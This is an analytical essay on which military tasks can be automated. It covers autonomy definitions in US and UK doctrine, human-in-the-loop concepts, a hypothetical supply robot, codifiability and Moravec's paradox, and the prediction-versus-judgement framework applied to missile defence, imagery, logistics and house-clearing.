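# The limits of automating military tasks: context, infantry work, and the case against full autonomy in command and control

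## What does it mean to automate a military task?

Armed forces automated some tasks decades ago and still keep others for people. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on warships, automates the task of firing at missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. According to the Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute and can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed. When the gun runs this way, nobody has to decide to shoot at a particular missile.

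By contrast, no army sends a machine to clear an occupied house on its own. Soldiers enter through a door, a window or a hole in the wall, move from room to room, fight whoever resists and try not to harm anyone else. Both jobs involve lethal force and can be decided in a second or two, so neither danger nor time pressure explains why people still clear houses when a machine has done the other job since 1980.

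Explaining what it means to automate a military task requires settled terms, but the current ones are not well settled. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Automation, autonomy and remote control

A task is a piece of work with a purpose and an end point, such as shooting down missiles approaching a ship, taking ammunition to a trench, or finding out who is in a house. Most tasks consist of smaller ones, and a machine can do some of these while a person does the others. *Automation* means having a machine do a task that a person did before. The machine doesn't have to be intelligent; anti-lock brakes, for example, automate the pumping of the brake pedal that careful drivers once did themselves.

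*Autonomy* means doing a particular task in given surroundings without continuous human control. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) gives the example of a self-driving car, which finds its own way to a destination that a person chose. The car is autonomous in driving but not in deciding where to go. Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, concluded that "full autonomy" is meaningless as a description of a whole machine. The term is useful when applied to a single task. A machine has *full autonomy* in a task if it does the whole task without needing a person to approve, watch or correct it.

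*Remote control* means that a person steers the machine from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link. People often mistake it for autonomy, since a drone looks the same from the ground whether or not somebody is flying it. In Ukraine, where both armies use ground robots and enormous numbers of drones, a person normally steers each machine the whole time.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of that war. By their count, one strike by a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the link to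 the pilot is cut, most of these drones crash or drift off course. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how much of the fighting people now do from a distance, not how autonomous the drones are.

Software already handles parts of a drone's flight, such as recognising a target or helping to navigate. Bondar and Mande are inconsistent about whether any drone does the whole job. They write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with one called V2U, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. V2U is the only example they name, so the more cautious claim is safer to rely on.

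### In, on and out of the loop

People can control a machine to varying degrees, which specialists describe by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which the machine senses something, selects an action and acts. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out* of the loop, the machine acts without anyone approving or supervising its actions. Such a machine need not be intelligent, as Scharre's examples include a land mine and a toaster.

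*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets the rules for developing and using such systems, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. If operators can step in and stop it, it is still autonomous, but "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

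Under the directive, a homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it after launch, because a person picked the target beforehand. The operator may also pick a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, however simple its software.

### What infantry and commanders do

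Infantry are soldiers who fight mainly on foot. They take ground from an enemy and hold it. They also patrol, dig, search buildings, evacuate the wounded, guard prisoners and deal with local civilians. The same soldier may do several of these in a day.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes one such day from the position of a platoon leader. In August 2009, a platoon of US Army Rangers fought a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet and taken casualties when, twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The snipers reported movement through their scopes, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

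This is one officer's memory of one mistake, and it does not reflect well on human judgement. But it shows how much of the work is figuring out where everyone is, from partial reports and after a night without rest.

*Command and control* (C2) is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and systems through which commanders do so. Doctrine distinguishes command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Australian version, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Day to day, a headquarters collects reports, keeps track of friendly and enemy units, works out possible plans, chooses one, issues orders and checks the results. These are separate tasks, and a machine might do some of them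 and not others.

Many Western armies, and NATO as an alliance, say they use *mission command*, a style of command that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve the purpose. An order might be: "Take the bridge by six in the morning, so that the relief column can cross the river before the enemy's reserves arrive. Do not shell the village." If the company finds that the enemy has already blown up the bridge, it can't carry out the order as written. But a captain who knows the purpose will look for a ford, because the commander wanted a crossing, and will know that a ford is probably no use if finding it takes until noon.

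Australian doctrine defines the commander's intent as a statement of purpose, method and end state, and holds that mission command is impossible without it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that armies differ a good deal in how closely they follow their own doctrine.

### The British forecast of 2018

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, or JCN 1/18) is an early official statement of the case for keeping people in these jobs. The ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre produced it in May 2018 at the direction of the chiefs of staff. It was meant to guide the development of the armed forces and help frame policy on automation and autonomy up to 2035, not to set rules or report research findings. Its main argument is that advantage will go to the side that best combines people and machines, not automatically to the side with the newest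 or most expensive algorithm.

The ministry forecast that the last roles to pass to machines would be those that need "contextual assessment and agile versatility in complex, cluttered and congested operating areas". *Context* means the facts, purposes and relationships around an event that determine what it means and what should be done. The ministry's example was a soldier on foot assaulting a position in a town, who must judge whether the figure ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. The soldier also has to open doors, climb ladders, use ropes and tools, and shift debris, which people do almost by instinct but robots could do only with exceptional difficulty or not at all. The forecast rested on a rule of thumb that machines do best at tasks people can *codify*, or state as explicit rules, measures and recognisable features.

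The ministry reasoned similarly about command. Commanders assess risk in context, so risk would remain a human responsibility, and mission command would come to include adjusting how much the machines did on their own as circumstances changed. The note also contains a sample order telling a robot to go to a map square, watch the area, report enemy military units, and otherwise keep silent except for a status report every three days. The order is clear but doesn't state a purpose, so if the enemy had moved to the next valley, nothing in it would send the robot after them. A commander could add a purpose, but it is less clear whether a machine could use it. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act as subordinates within a commander's intent, but they accept that intent and mission orders carry over to machines only partly.

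The ministry's forecast does not rule out eventually automating the roles it places last, and it gives no year for any particular role. The note covers only *narrow AI*, meaning software optimised for specific tasks. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, equally well. The ministry warned that the note's assumptions would no longer be valid if such a machine were close to being developed.

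The general-purpose models of 2026, which learn from broad data and can do many tasks that nobody built them for, fit neither description well. They are much broader than the software the ministry had in mind, but they cannot be applied to every problem, as the ministry said general intelligence could be. The forecast may have been sound for narrow AI, and the conditions it depended on may now be disappearing.

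In the note, the ministry treated autonomy as dependent on the task and surroundings as well as the machine, and observed that people use the word for different things. It said that Britain operated no lethal autonomous weapons and planned none, but accepted that the Phalanx gun and similar systems were "very highly automated". Under the American definition, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon when it selects and engages targets by itself.

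### Ability, trust and permission

People arguing about military machines often confuse three questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether anyone can trust it to, and whether a state should allow it to.

Trials or combat can establish whether a machine can perform a task, but trusting it means expecting it to perform well next time. A robot that has cleared a mock house in nine of ten attempts has shown some ability. A commander would still want to know what happens when it fails, and whether an enemy who has studied it could make it fail. In 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that both what machines can do and what people trust them to do would limit their use. It said that trust depends on understanding how a system works, being able to predict it, familiarity, and the context of use. The American directive similarly requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon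 will work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

Whether a military task may be automated is a matter of law, ethics and policy. The 2023 US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) sets out to correct the common misconception that US policy requires a human in the loop. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding.

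The department exempts some systems from that review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The exemption covers a supervised gun that shoots down missiles but not a robot that chooses for itself whom to shoot inside a house, though the directive would not ban such a robot outright. These rules may change, since CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

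How well a machine can perform a task can affect whether it should be used. The UK Ministry of Defence accepted that some highly automated weapons might comply better than other weapons with the legal duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. A state might then struggle to justify not using them.

Ramos's article makes separate claims about whether a machine can do a soldier's work and whether it should. The first is that AI "structurally cannot replace" what people do in close ground combat, which a good enough machine would disprove. The second is that handing over the lethal decision would be a mistake, though Ramos grants that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome in 2009. If the reason is that a person must answer for the shooting, the second claim could still hold even if a machine shot more accurately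 than a tired platoon. A person did answer for the decision on the ridge in Khowst, where Ramos immediately told the commander that both the decision and the responsibility for it had been the platoon leader's own.

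## Is autonomy a property of the machine or of the situation?

In Annex A of its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that autonomy, in technical and tactical discussions, is an "emergent property". It appears when a machine's combined abilities exceed what the task and surroundings demand, so that nobody has to control the machine continuously. If that is right, whether a robot is autonomous depends on what it is supposed to do and where, though people usually talk about autonomy as something a machine has, like its weight.

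### Capability against demand

The ministry's idea amounts to comparing a machine's abilities with the demands of a task in given surroundings, such as finding the way, crossing the ground, noticing obstacles and recognising when the job is finished. The machine can work autonomously in that task and place if it can meet, without help, every demand that would otherwise keep a person at the controls. The demands can change while the machine stays the same. Strength in one ability also rarely makes up for weakness in another. Better cameras, for example, won't get a wheeled robot up a staircase.

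Autonomy in this sense depends on both the machine and the situation, just as whether a ladder is long enough depends on both the ladder and the wall. The word "emergent" makes this relationship sound more mysterious than it is.

Very simple devices can pass the test. The ministry's example is the landmine, which has no computer. Its task is to explode when something heavy enough presses on it, and a spring or a fuse can do that for years with nobody present. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), make the same point about the thermostat. It runs a heating system without help because the task is narrow and conditions in the house are mild. It may stop working properly outdoors in Antarctica. A walking robot with cameras and a powerful processor can do far more than either device, but it isn't autonomous in searching a house if it needs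 an operator at every closed door.

The landmine also shows a weakness in the idea, because whether the mine counts as autonomous depends on how someone describes its task. The mine does its task perfectly if the task is to explode under pressure, but it cannot do the task of stopping enemy soldiers and sparing farmers, because it has no way to tell them apart. People can therefore justify calling a machine autonomous, or refusing to, by defining its task more narrowly or more broadly.

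### Being able to work alone and being allowed to

Bradshaw and three co-authors, specialists in how people and machines work together, wrote their paper in response to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. They thought much of the confusion came from using "autonomy" for two properties that a machine can have in different degrees: *self-sufficiency*, its ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control.

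NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a mistake could have been very costly, a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this *under-reliance*: people restrict a machine that could handle the situation by itself. The opposite error is *over-trust*, when people leave a machine alone in a situation beyond its abilities. A machine that is neither capable nor allowed to act by itself is a burden to its operators. Even a capable machine left to act by itself can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

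A Defense Science Board task force found that the US armed forces relied too little on autonomy. The services made inconsistent use of proven software for automatic take-off and landing and for returning to base after a lost radio link. The task force blamed poor design and a lack of trust, among other causes.

The ministry's comparison lacks this distinction. A machine is self-sufficient in a particular task and surroundings if it is capable enough to handle them. Whether it works without continuous control also depends on what its owners permit. If a supply robot could drive a road alone but a soldier is under orders to steer it, the robot is self-sufficient on that road but still under remote control.

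### Why "levels of autonomy" mislead

Engineers have often tried to rank machines by autonomy. Many of their scales derive from one that the American engineer Thomas Sheridan helped draw up in the 1970s, which ranges from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without asking. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan intended his work for NASA as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Later planners treated the levels as successive goals for machines, each harder to reach than the last.

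The board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended that the department abandon the levels. A mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and the split between person and computer can differ for each. An aircraft might hold its course by itself while one person points its camera and another decides what the pictures mean. The aircraft then has no single level of autonomy, and the split may change again when it comes in to land.

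Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels of autonomy don't always have a clear order. A machine may be high in self-directedness but low in self-sufficiency, and a single number can't show both. They also object that levels encourage designers to treat very different kinds of work as interchangeable, as though automating a calculation were like automating part of a team's conversation.

They repeat the board's related complaint that people treat autonomy as a "widget", a part that a supplier can bolt on. In their account, autonomy describes how the machine, the work and the situation interact. A better camera or planning program may make autonomy possible in some situations, but autonomy is not a property of any component.

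Scales are useful for comparing systems. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) reviews researchers who regard levels as vital for this purpose, and a buyer choosing between two robots needs some way to compare them. The critics' arguments count against giving a whole machine one number, but much less against scoring one function under stated conditions.

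### The three axes of ALFUS

In the 2000s, a working group led by Hui-Min Huang of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), one attempt to include operating conditions in the autonomy score. According to Pittman, Huang and colleagues held that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity".

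ALFUS has three axes. *Mission complexity* covers how many subtasks there are, how they depend on each other and how much planning they need. *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, obstacles, weather, communications and anything else around the machine that makes the work harder. *Human independence* covers how little the machine relies on people. A machine that needs no help with an easy mission on easy ground scores high on human independence but low on the other two axes, which distinguishes it from a machine that needs no help in a ruined city.

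A hypothetical supply robot carries 200 kilograms of water and ammunition from a depot to an infantry company eight kilometres away. It has wheels, cameras, a stored map, a satellite-positioning receiver and a radio link to an operator.

On the first journey, the vehicle follows a mapped road in daylight. It can locate itself by satellite, its cameras detect parked cars, and its wheels suit the surface. Suppose it completes 19 of 20 such trips without help. The operator could do something else for most of the day.

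On the second journey, the company has moved into a town that artillery has flattened. The map shows streets that are now heaps of brick. Jamming has blocked the satellite signal, so the robot can only estimate its position from its wheels and cameras, and the wheels slip. Loose cables look much like grass. Suppose it completes 2 of 20 trips without help.

| | Mapped road, good link | Jammed rubble |
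|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Low: one load, one destination, a known route | Higher: same load and destination, but the robot must find a new route |
| Environmental complexity | Low: firm surface, few obstacles, working positioning | High: debris, no reliable map or position, jamming |
| Human independence | High: 19 of 20 trips without help | Low: 2 of 20 trips without help |

The robot has the same hardware and software in both columns, but it is autonomous on the road and not in the rubble.

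An operator might rescue many of the failed trips. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a paper about software assistants, measures the share of tasks completed with at most *k* human interventions. By this measure, the robot scores 95 per cent on the road at *k* = 0. In the rubble it scores 10 per cent at *k* = 0 and might reach 80 per cent if an operator could help as often as necessary. But the jamming has also cut the operator's link, so the score stays at 10 per cent however large *k* is.

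The surroundings that make the robot need a human operator therefore also cut it off from that operator. The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2018 that the more a machine can do for itself, the less radio capacity it needs for remote control and the better it withstands jamming. The supply robot isn't capable enough to go on alone and nobody can steer it, so it stops in the street with the company's water.

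A commander could restore the robot's autonomy without improving the robot. Soldiers could walk out to collect the load where the road ends, which would leave the robot with a task it can do. Engineers could also clear and mark a lane. An enemy can do the reverse by cratering the road or switching on a jammer, and has every reason to. A factory owner who rearranges the floor to suit a robot has no enemy trying to undo the changes.

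The machine still matters. A tracked robot that can navigate by camera alone might manage both journeys, and it would be fair to call it the more autonomous of the two robots, meaning that its abilities meet the demands of a wider range of situations. That range is a property of the machine, but whether the robot is autonomous on a given day depends on whether that day's situation falls within the range.

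### What follows for testing, buying and "full autonomy"

A test result depends on the test conditions as much as on the machine. The robot's 19 successes on the road are almost no evidence of how it would perform in the town. The Defense Science Board identified a similar problem in 2012. No autonomous uncrewed system had formally completed operational testing before US forces sent it to the field, because the systems were needed urgently in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the experience with them came from places where American aircraft flew unchallenged, so the services had learned mainly how the machines performed when the enemy could do little to interfere with them.

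More thorough testing is hard because nobody can list every condition a machine will meet, and the software may respond differently each time. The board wanted simulations, better test ranges and trials that included the people who would use the system at each level of command. Pittman points out that existing measures of autonomy work only during design or testing, and that a machine in operation may turn out more or less autonomous than its designers stated. Pittman proposes comparing a machine's observed actions with what a person would have done. This could help identify an enemy's autonomous machines, but the proposal is only a sketch and has not been tested.

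Buyers should specify both the work and the surroundings. A contract for a "level 4" supply robot leaves both undefined. A contract could require delivery of 200 kilograms over eight kilometres of broken ground, at night, without satellite positioning, with no more than one call for help in ten trips. In *Trusted Autonomy*, Wheeler (2015) moved in this direction for Australia's defence science agency, with a framework that assesses the system's technical specification, the complexity of its mission, the context in which it is used and the trust people place in it.

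The Defense Science Board warned against treating autonomy as a discrete component, but it also told the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, in a package that the government owned and other firms could modify. These recommendations are compatible if the separation concerns ownership and upgrades. The army may own one driving program and load it onto two trucks with different brakes and sensors, but it can't assume that a test result from one truck holds for the other.

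Buyers can also misjudge how much labor automation will save. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Someone still has to plan a self-driving robot's trips, monitor them and recover it from ditches, and commanders will probably fill the freed time with more deliveries. The board likewise warned of unexpected increases in manpower when the services added technology without considering the larger system.

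These objections apply most strongly to the phrase "full autonomy". The board told commanders that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a Navy SEAL, a member of the US Navy's special forces, who looks highly independent but relies on a team, which relies on the wider mission. Henrik Sommer, a Danish brigadier general, similarly writes in the preface to *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, that truly autonomous systems do not exist outside science fiction.

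This is correct about whole machines, and it fits Scharre's view that the phrase is useful only for single tasks. The board went further and said that people supervise all machines to some degree, which is harder to accept. A mine that has been in a field for thirty years, and was buried by an army that has since dissolved, has no supervisor in any useful sense. Full autonomy is therefore possible for a particular task in a particular place, sometimes with primitive technology, and the interesting disputes are about which tasks and places.

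Bradshaw and colleagues also predicted in 2013 that even the most capable machines would remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. General-purpose AI models have since made that prediction look too confident. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because someone still has to find out which situations a machine can cope with, even if a more general machine can cope with more of them.

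### Measuring AI agents by how people use them

Researchers who study AI *agents*, programs that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, have recently faced the same question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria in use, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability tests. These tests measure what an agent can do, but not how much freedom people give it.

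Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examined autonomy in actual use. The company analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and recorded how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps with new models if the length of a stretch depended on ability alone.

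Users' behaviour also changed with experience. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped checking every action and started watching for problems. Anthropic concluded that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" but arises from the model, the user and the product together. The British annex takes a similar view, though Anthropic based its conclusion on records of software agents at work.

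The evidence has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, mostly in programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Working time is also a poor measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner without being less autonomous. The longest working stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled. Nobody was trying to sabotage the programmers' surroundings. The study supports the claim that a machine's autonomy in practice can differ from the autonomy it is capable of, but it can't show how quickly soldiers would or should come to trust a robot.

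Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, seem to take the opposite side, arguing that autonomy is a design decision separate from both the agent's capability and its environment. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can keep a capable agent's tools and surroundings fixed and still choose whether it needs permission for every step or for none.

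They are right about that, but they are describing self-directedness, whereas the British annex describes self-sufficiency. The two accounts conflict only if both must define the same word. The environment also affects how Feng and colleagues would measure autonomy. They would run an agent without help, then add human involvement until it reached a pass mark. How much help it needed would depend on the task and the setting, as it did for the supply robot.

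### The case for a fixed threshold

Lawyers and procurement officials have good reason to dislike a definition of autonomy that depends on the situation. A court has to decide whether a rule covers a particular machine, and a buyer has to decide whether the supplier has delivered. If the same machine can be autonomous in some conditions and not in others, a government can promise never to build autonomous weapons and then argue that each new weapon doesn't qualify as one.

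British policy gave critics grounds for that suspicion. The UK Ministry of Defence's official definition required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no machine of the time could do. Article 36, a group that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the definition described technology so far in the future that it constrained nothing. Britain could sound responsible by saying it had no plans for autonomous weapons while giving its weapons more and more autonomy. A House of Lords committee had asked for a definition like the rest of the world's, and ministers had refused.

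Annex A did not resolve the problem. In its technical sense of "autonomous", even a landmine could qualify. In its ethical and legal sense, which involves agency and independent decision-making, no machine would qualify in the foreseeable future. The ministry then repeated its pledge about lethal autonomous weapons using the second sense, so the pledge would not apply to any machine in the foreseeable future.

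No machine met Britain's threshold, but a fixed definition of the machine can also cover too much. The ministry recalled that Nevada, when it first legalised driverless cars, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted artificial intelligence for human decisions. The wording unintentionally included ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, so nearly every new car faced heavy sales restrictions. Legislators soon repealed the definition.

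Article 36 criticized the shifting definitions but did not ask for a better threshold of the same kind. It welcomed a third passage in the annex, where the ministry said it was more useful to treat autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task, which could vary from one function to another. The group thought Britain would be wise not to rush into a new definition. It wanted rules that mention the situation, with the government spelling out what human control it would keep over identifying targets and applying force in particular places and at particular times.

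Such rules can be definite. Aviation authorities already permit some aircraft to fly in clear weather but not in cloud. Feng and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which an outside body issues a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy for one agent in one environment and lapses if either changes. For the supply robot, the rule might allow it to drive unsupervised on surveyed roads, in daylight, at no more than 20 kilometres an hour, as long as its positioning system works. The legal and policy rules for weapons are more difficult, but they can take the same form.

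This answers the charge that a contextual definition can excuse anything, provided that someone writes down the conditions before the machine sets out, but it doesn't settle who checks them on the way. A pilot can see cloud ahead, whereas a robot travelling alone has to detect for itself that it has left the conditions its owners approved. An enemy may also be trying to hide the change, for example by sending a false satellite signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing human approval as an agent demonstrates reliability. On a supply route, a long record of safe trips would justify that only until the enemy had studied the record too.

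## What makes a task easy or hard to automate?

An army can easily write down the limits it might set for a supply robot, such as surveyed roads, daylight and a top speed, but much of what a soldier knows is harder to write down. The UK Ministry of Defence based its 2018 forecast on that difference. It advised judging how hard a task will be to automate by how readily people can codify it, or put it into explicit rules. The ministry considered the mental effort a task takes to be a poor guide, although people often rely on it.

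This rule suggests that some well-paid work may be vulnerable to automation. The ministry listed accounting, insurance estimation, legal document review and medical diagnosis as work that was proving automatable, and waiting on tables and caring for elderly people as work that was proving difficult to automate. In an army, software might take over a staff officer's stock calculations long before a robot could carry a wounded private downstairs.

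The ministry also thought that programs tend to break down on problems unlike their training data, while people can usually get some result by adapting a skill they already have. For example, a soldier who has never seen a particular kind of gate will try pushing it, lifting it and climbing over it.

### Moravec's paradox and tacit knowledge

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had gone further in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". In its popular form, *Moravec's paradox* holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the work involved.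 Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people have not yet mastered it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in January 2026 that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each scored for its difficulty to people and to machines. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those tasks out is bound to make the rest look like a paradox.

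Computer vision used to be a standard example of something machines could not do. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on examples, sharply improved object recognition. An army that had relied on the paradox in its planning would have wrongly expected machines to remain unable to recognise a truck.

This criticism applies less to the British rule, because the ministry said only that human effort is a poor guide to automation, not that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and the other way round. Narayanan's explanation is also useful for military tasks. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can give a program instant, accurate marks on millions of legal arguments. Similarly, a gun crew finds out within seconds whether it hit a missile, but an officer may not find out for months whether a raid turned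 a village against the army.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that some everyday skills are hard to codify because we know more than we can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. This is *tacit knowledge*, knowing how to do something without being able to fully explain how.

In 2014 the economist David Autor applied Polanyi's point to jobs. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers took over work whose steps people could state, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. Jobs that depended on persuasion, judgement or adapting to untidy physical surroundings were harder to automate. Autor saw two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, for example by clearing a lane for the supply robot, or they can let a machine infer the rules from examples. The second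 approach weakens the codifying rule, because people don't have to state what the machine can learn from data.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb, a business-school professor, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, treat modern machine learning as an inexpensive source of *prediction*, which means using data to fill in missing information. Labelling a photograph "tank" is a prediction in this sense, and so is estimating when an engine will fail.

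A decision also requires data, judgement and action. *Judgement* means deciding which outcomes matter and what is worth giving up for them. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, by Goldfarb and Lindsay in The National Interest, uses the example of carrying an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

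According to one economic argument, as prediction gets cheaper, the good data and clear judgement needed alongside it become more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. On this reasoning, armies that rely more on AI will find people more important, not less.

They make an exception for judgement that people can settle in advance. If a commander can state exactly what should follow from each prediction, a machine can apply that one decision thousands of times, and senior commanders tend to hold the authority. If the right action depends on the details, a person, often a junior one, has to judge each case. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses determine the treatment but the treatment of diabetes varies with the patient.

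Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay, had already sorted military tasks along these lines.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

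Many tasks will probably be fully automated where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Where goals are clear but data are poor, a task can look ready for automation, but a machine may efficiently do the wrong thing, such as firing on civilians or its own side. Where data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, software can sort information and suggest options, but people have to check its work and notice when a change of mission has made the data irrelevant. Strategy and command stay with people because the data are poor and the judgement is difficult.

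Unlike the codifying rule, this scheme separates whether a machine can tell what situation it is in from whether people agree on what to do about it. But an organisation can partly choose which row a task belongs in. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat. It draws on phone records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Most of what is public about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. An army can define the judgement on paper by setting a cut-off for the score, but that doesn't make it easier to tell whether a man who keeps moving house is a fighter or a refugee.

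### Why business is easier than war

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that good data and settled goals come from institutions, meaning the laws, standards, contracts and habits that make people's behaviour regular. A ride-hailing company can automate route-finding and billing because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips, and because passenger and company agree on what the trip is for.

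War undermines the conditions that make tasks easy to automate. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods. Wars are rare, and each differs from the last, so old records may mislead. Allies, ministers and generals often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay therefore thinks that AI's success in business is a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions for tasks suited to machine learning, and Lindsay applies them to war. They include large sets of examples, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning that need common sense, and no special dexterity. He thinks war complicates all eight, though tolerance for error looks easier to meet than the rest because commanders already accept that some bombs will miss. Another condition is that what the machine has learned should not change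 quickly. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, that condition will be harder to meet.

Lindsay argues that some military work is repeatable because armies have doctrine, drills, forms and standard procedures. The more institutionalised a task is, the more likely its automation is to succeed, so he expects the best results in logistics, personnel, medicine and administration.

### Four tasks compared

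Applying both tests to four military tasks gives the following results.

| Task | Can people codify it? | Data | Judgement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile near a ship | Yes: speed, range, heading | Plentiful, from physics and test firings | Settled beforehand | Automation |
| Sorting imagery | Hardly: nobody can define a tank in pixels | Plentiful for common objects | Easy for "is it a tank?", difficult for "should we attack it?" | People and machines together |
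| Driving supplies forward | The goal, yes; the driving, partly | Plentiful on ordinary roads, sparse near the front | Mostly settled | Risky automation |
| Clearing a building | No | Sparse | Difficult | People |

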